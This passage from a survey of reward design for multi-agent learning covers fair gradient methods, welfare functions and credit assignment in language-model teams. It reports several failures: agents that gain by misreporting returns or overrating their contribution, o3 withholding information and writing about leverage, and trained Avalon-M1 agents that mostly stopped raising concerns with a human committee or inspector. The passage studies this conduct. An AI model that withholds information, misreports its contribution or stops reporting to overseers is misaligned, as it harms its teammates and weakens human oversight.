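3. If there is a conflict and the agent earns no more than the team average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would harm the team: g_own − (g_own · g_team / |g_team|²)g_team.
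4. If there is a conflict and the agent earns more than the average, it follows the team's gradient after removing the part that would harm the agent.

Suppose g_own = (3, −1) and g_team = (0, 2). Their inner product is −2. A poorer agent moves along (3, 0), which raises its own return without changing the team's. A richer agent moves along (0.6, 1.8), which raises the team's return without changing its own.

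Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough update of this kind lowers neither objective. They also claim that each agent's return converges to the team average if conflicts keep recurring, but this needs a further condition. If a policy has a single adjustable number, such as the probability of leaving a coin to a partner, two conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Removing the harmful part leaves an update of zero, so the probability doesn't change, however unequal the returns are. Because the method avoids updates that would lower the better-off agent's return, it can prevent a gap from opening while everyone is still improving, but may be unable to close one that already exists.

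The table shows Gini coefficients from tests with four training runs per method. "Fixed blend" uses the formula in step 2 at all times, with τ = 0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Clean Up and 0.8 in Harvest, a version of Commons Harvest.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Average team reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
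| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Fixed blend | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad gave agents the most equal returns in two games and came close in the third, Harvest. Inequity aversion was slightly more equal there, but its agents picked few apples. In Clean Up, FCGrad's average return was similar to that of agents trained on the team average, and its worst-off agent earned more than under any other method.

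Switching from the average team reward to a fixed blend of team and individual rewards, without any special treatment of conflicts, accounts for 92% of FCGrad's improvement in Unfair Coins and 87% in Clean Up, but only 40% in Harvest. Keeping some individual reward gives a neglected agent a reason to collect something for itself.

AgA did much worse in Kim and Sycara's tests than in those by Li and colleagues. Its equality in Clean Up was 0.67 instead of 0.96, and its agents struggled to learn the task. This could be because Kim and Sycara placed two agents near the river and two near the apples, which makes equality harder to achieve, or because they defined the collective return as a plain average with no equality term.

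### The case against fair welfare functions

The most obvious objection to these welfare functions is that they lower the total reward. Full equality in Unfair Coins reduces it from 16 to 9, because each coin the red agent takes from the green agent destroys 2 units. Protecting the worst-off agent reduced the total much less in Job Scheduling, where agents could take turns, and in Clean Up, where they could share the cleaning. The loss depends on how much value a transfer destroys, and a designer who doesn't know this in advance can't predict how much a given welfare function will reduce the total.

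Another objection is that the amount of protection depends on how the designer records the rewards. For the earlier agents with returns of 10 and 2, the table shows how many times as much an extra unit counts for the poorer agent as for the richer one. The unit is always the original one, however the rewards are recorded.

| Recorded returns | Log of product | Generalized Gini (1/2, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
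| 10 and 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 and 92 (90 added to both) | 1.1 | 2 |
| 100 and 2 (richer agent's unit made ten times smaller) | 5 | 0.2 |

Adding a constant to every agent's return can almost remove the protection that the product of returns gives the worst-off agent, and changing the unit of one agent's return can make Gini welfare favour the richer agent. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply α-fairness directly to their traffic task because waiting times made the rewards negative. Adding a constant would make the returns positive, but its size would then determine how strongly the method protects the worst-off junction.

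Noisy return estimates also cause problems. When the objective is the log of the product of returns, an agent with a return of 0.01 early in training has a weight of 100, so a tiny error in estimating its return can dominate the update. Gini weights can't grow like this, but they jump when two agents swap ranks. If the agents' true returns are almost equal, random errors keep switching which one has the larger weight.

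The methods also rely on honest reports. SOTO agents share their estimated returns, which is harmless when one designer trains them all. If the agents had different owners, an owner could gain by understating its agent's return. When welfare is the log of the product of the agents' returns, the gains of an agent that earns 10 but reports 2 would count five times as much as they should.

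## Teams of language models: one reward for a joint answer

When several language models answer a maths question together, the simplest reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The models may write thousands of words to each other first, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped. As in the earlier cases, a designer can give every model this reward, work out a separate reward for each, or combine the two. The designer can also skip training and tell existing models to work for the group.

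### Training several roles at once

A single network often plays every role, with different instructions for each. In ReMA, a 2025 system, a meta-thinking agent plans the solution and a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns until the reasoning agent gives a final answer.

Many of these systems learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question:

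1. The team answers the question several times, in separate conversations.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives conversation j a reward R_j.
3. It calculates the advantage A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / sd(R), where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the attempts.
4. Training makes the messages in conversations with a positive advantage more likely and those in conversations with a negative advantage less likely.

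If one of four conversations ends with the right answer, its advantage is 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. With a shared reward, both agents' messages in the successful conversation get the 1.73. If the reasoning agent sent a blank message while its partner solved the problem, training reinforces the blank message as well as the solution.

### Separate and blended rewards

Separate rewards are easiest to define when each agent produces something that a program can check. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) trains a planner, a coder and an answerer to handle questions about tables, using GRPO with a different reward for each. It trains them one after another, so no agent learns alongside a partner that is changing. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains separate networks for a main agent and its sub-agents, each with its own objective.

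The reward can also apply to part of a message. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) scores the information an agent shares, the questions it asks and the answer it gives in private. If a message contains a useful fact followed by a question, each part gets its own score.

When agents have separate rewards, the designer must also choose what to compare each reward with. Suppose a planner usually earns about 0.9 and a coder about 0.1. If the program subtracts their joint average of 0.5 from each reward, nearly everything the planner writes looks good and nearly everything the coder writes looks bad. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes how a shared average makes training unstable. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists a method that avoids this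 by normalising each agent's advantages separately.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, propose a blend called SEPO for a Thinker, which works on the problem, and a Solver, which reads the Thinker's reasoning and answers. Both agents rate their own contribution and their partner's. The program turns these ratings into shares that add up to about 1 and can then subtract each agent's average share over the group of attempts, which leaves a bonus b_i. The reward is

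r_i = 1 + 0.2b_i if the answer is right, and r_i = −1 − (−0.2b_i)·(−1) = −1 − 0.2b_i if it is wrong.

A Thinker with a share of 0.7 and an average of 0.5 receives 1.04 for a right answer and −1.04 for a wrong one. The weights of 1 and 0.2 correspond to τ = 0.83, although the individual part of the reward is an opinion about who contributed, not a separate result. If training also covers the ratings, an agent in a team that is usually right can increase its reward by overrating itself.

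| Reward | What determines agent i's update in conversation j | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (τ = 1) | A_j, the same for every agent | ReMA |
| Individual | The advantage of its own reward r_i,j | Mixture-of-Minds |
| Blended | The advantage of R_j ± 0.2b_i,j | SEPO |

### An agent that sends blank messages

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that ReMA's shared reward produced the kind of lazy agent that Sunehag and colleagues had described in small mazes. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages or repeated what the meta-thinking agent had written. Both agents are rewarded for a right answer, and sending a useful message does not reduce that reward, so the laziness does not come from an incentive to free-ride.

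To measure an agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one message and calculated how much this changed its predictions for the next message. As training went on, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew. An agent whose messages have almost no effect can't be contributing much, though a large effect can also come from a mistake that misleads the partner.

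Telling the agents not to give trivial replies helped a little. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the score was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after training with ReMA and 75.6% with the added instruction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training rule encourages laziness because it divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. A message in a correct two-turn conversation therefore gets three times the weight of one in a correct six-turn conversation, and conversations with a lazy agent were shorter early in training.

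This explanation is incomplete, because the same division triples the penalty for a message in a wrong two-turn conversation. Zhang and colleagues say that shorter conversations receive a smaller penalty, which contradicts their formula. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so if short and long conversations are right equally often, rewards and penalties cancel for both. The division is therefore unlikely to start a drift towards short conversations, but it could speed one up if short conversations already do better, perhaps because an unskilled reasoning agent introduces errors.

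Their cure, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two individual terms to the shared advantage:

A_step = A + αC + βS.

C measures a message's influence, averaged over similar messages in the other conversations so that the exact wording matters less. The published formula gives influential messages a negative score, so the program presumably reverses the sign. S applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and starts again. It is positive if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and negative in the opposite cases. The program rescales all three terms to the same spread, so the team weight is roughly τ = 1/(1 + α + β).

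The table gives scores in percent. The averages cover seven sets of maths problems. 7B and 14B refer to networks with about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Training | MATH500, 7B | Average, 7B | Average, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 74.4 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent, GRPO | 75.5 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 78.6 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

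ReMA improved the average by almost 2 points, but its two agents still did worse than a single agent trained alone. Dr. MAMR's agents did better than that single agent.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and tested the 7B team on four of the problem sets. The full method averaged 50.0%. The average fell to 43.6% without the influence term, 45.0% with the division by turns restored and 47.2% without the restart term. A single agent averaged 46.2% on the same sets. Some of these sets are small, and the drop from 20% to 13.3% on one of them is only two problems. Part of the overall gain may come from more stable training, since ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps.

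### Rewarding the agent that made the difference

Li and colleagues also propose CCPO, which gives the Thinker a difference reward, the joint result minus the Solver's result alone. The Thinker gets 1 if the Solver is right only with help, 0 if the Solver is right both with and without help, and −1 if the help turns a right answer into a wrong one. The Solver's reward combines the joint result with the Solver's result alone, because there would be no answer without the Solver.

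In their tests with GRPO, CCPO scored higher than a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. It was ahead on MATH500 with all four networks, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. CCPO also needed extra computation to measure what the Solver could do alone.

Li and colleagues argue that CCPO discourages free-riding because a redundant Thinker gets no reward. But as with other difference rewards, the subtraction doesn't change the Thinker's average update, so it can only help by reducing noise.

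That benefit should be larger in larger teams. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) tested this in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. In their teams, every agent answers the same question, and a program called a router picks one answer to submit. They compared a shared reward, a difference reward and "winner-take-all", where only the agent whose answer is submitted is rewarded.

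Winner-take-all is an individual reward (τ = 0), and it can mislead the agents. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer otherwise, and both answers are correct. Agent 1 earns 0.8 on average, but without agent 1, agent 2 would have earned that 0.8 and the team would score just as well. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the error in an agent's average update always comes from such displaced reward.

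The main experiment used teams of nine small language models, trained on school maths problems. The router picked answers at random, so an agent could not take reward from others by improving its answers, and all three rewards had the same average update. Each entry in the table is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over ten trained copies. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the network.

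| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy with the difference reward beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of these rates, four of the ten copies with a shared reward became much worse than an untrained agent, but none with the difference reward did. Ben-Gal and Tong had registered their main prediction before training, which makes this result more convincing.

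With three agents, the difference reward had no advantage. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points with the shared reward and by 3.3 to 3.4 points with two versions of the difference reward. This fits the noise measurements for one of the roles, where the difference reward reduced noise less in smaller teams. With three agents, updates from a shared reward were about 2.4 times as noisy as those from a difference reward, compared with 6.7 times with six agents and 11 times with nine.

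Winner-take-all also did better than the shared reward at all three learning rates, but only because the random router removed its main fault. With routers that judge the answers, winner-take-all did worse in all eight small systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the updates exactly. A blend of the two rewards might combine a less noisy signal with a better objective, but they did not test one.

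### Nine agents without separate credit

A shared reward can also work with nine agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a company with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who communicate on a message board and share files. The program adds up the rewards the agents earn on a task, compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, and applies the resulting advantage to every agent.

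Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, companies with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. They did worse than the single agent on two of the three coding benchmarks. On the benchmarks where the company was ahead, a single agent that had to write as much text as the company closed about four fifths of the gap, but took about three times as long.

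The share of attempts in which a specialist planned to help a teammate or offered to do so also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share with at least one review of another agent's work rose from 40% to 67%. The designers created part of the pressure to use a team by penalising companies that hired fewer specialists than allowed. Tasks also had a time limit, so an idle specialist could reduce the company's reward.

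Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with separate credit, so their results show that a shared reward can be enough, but not that it is best. They used large batches of 200 to 900 groups of attempts per update, which averages out some of the noise. They doubt the approach would work for hundreds of agents.

Training on a collective reward did not make the agents more cooperative in general. During training, Zarov and colleagues tested them on games they had not practised. In a public goods game, the agents at first contributed about half of what they had, on average. This rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended back near half. When agents could punish each other, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

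In a stag hunt with eight agents, the hunt succeeded only if at least six chose the stag. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of hunting hares, which was also the obstacle in the earlier stag hunt. Their reasoning did not become more selfish.

The company's collective reward does not account for people outside it, and the agents reported less to them as training continued. In one scenario, the agents never overrode a human committee, but the share of runs in which they raised a concern with the committee or an outside inspector fell from 100% to at most 7%. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation.

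### Telling agents to work for the group

A reward changes a network during training, while an instruction is only text that the network reads. A model told to maximise the group's revenue may never have been rewarded for doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether such an instruction is enough to make models help each other when helping has no downside for the helper.

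Ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public list shows who has what. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps a copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it completes and nothing for helping, but its instructions are to cooperate and maximise the total revenue.

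An agent that considers only its own revenue has no reason to send a piece or to withhold it. Any team weight above zero would make helping worthwhile, as with the shared key. A simple program that asks for everything it needs and answers every request completes 204 tasks.

To locate the failures, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies. In another test, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The first column of figures shows the percentage of requests that received a truthful reply. It can exceed 100 because agents also sent pieces without being asked. The other columns show completed tasks as a percentage of 204.

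| Model | Requests answered | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108 | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 95 | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45 | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 |
| o3 | 60 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 |
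| GPT-4.1-mini | 77 | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the program made its requests, so its main weakness was asking for information. Agents using o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed over 90% of the possible tasks when replies were automatic but under 20% when they had to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld information.

The evidence for this is strong for o3, which wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its private notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, and automating the requests cut its score from 50% to 17%. If withholding were the only problem, automating the requests should not have lowered the score so much. Perhaps o3-mini could not handle the larger number of messages.

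The bonus nearly tripled o3's output and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%. It rewards individual agents for helping rather than giving them a share of the team's revenue, so they also earn it for sending pieces that nobody needs. An agent that starts with ten pieces could earn $90,000 by sending all of them to each of the nine other agents. This does no harm here because messages are free, but the extra messages could overwhelm a team with limited time to read.

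Clearer instructions also helped. When Yadav and colleagues told the agents to request what they needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks immediately, GPT-5-mini reached 77% and DeepSeek-R1 82%, both higher than with the bonus. The instructions helped o3 less than the bonus did (31% against 49%). GPT-5-mini's result suggests that an agent may fail to share partly because it doesn't work out that sharing serves its stated goal.

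More capable models were not consistently more or less cooperative (the correlation between general ability and tasks completed was 0.16). With only eight models, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. All eight date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### Which results carry over from small games

Lazy agents, noise that grows with team size, and the benefit of difference rewards in large enough teams all appear in language-model teams. Evidence that individual rewards mislead language models is less complete. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that winner-take-all rewards can be misleading and confirmed it in small exact systems, but the error was too small to detect when they measured language models.

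None of these experiments trained the same language-model team at a range of team weights, so they don't show whether performance peaks somewhat below τ = 1, as it did in Clean Up. SEPO used one fixed weight, and Dr. MAMR changed the training rule along with the reward. The experiments also didn't test raising τ gradually, as OpenAI did in Dota 2, or training language models on the product or minimum of their returns. Yadav and colleagues' game would be a good setting for testing τ, because the agents' own revenues and the group's total are easy to calculate.
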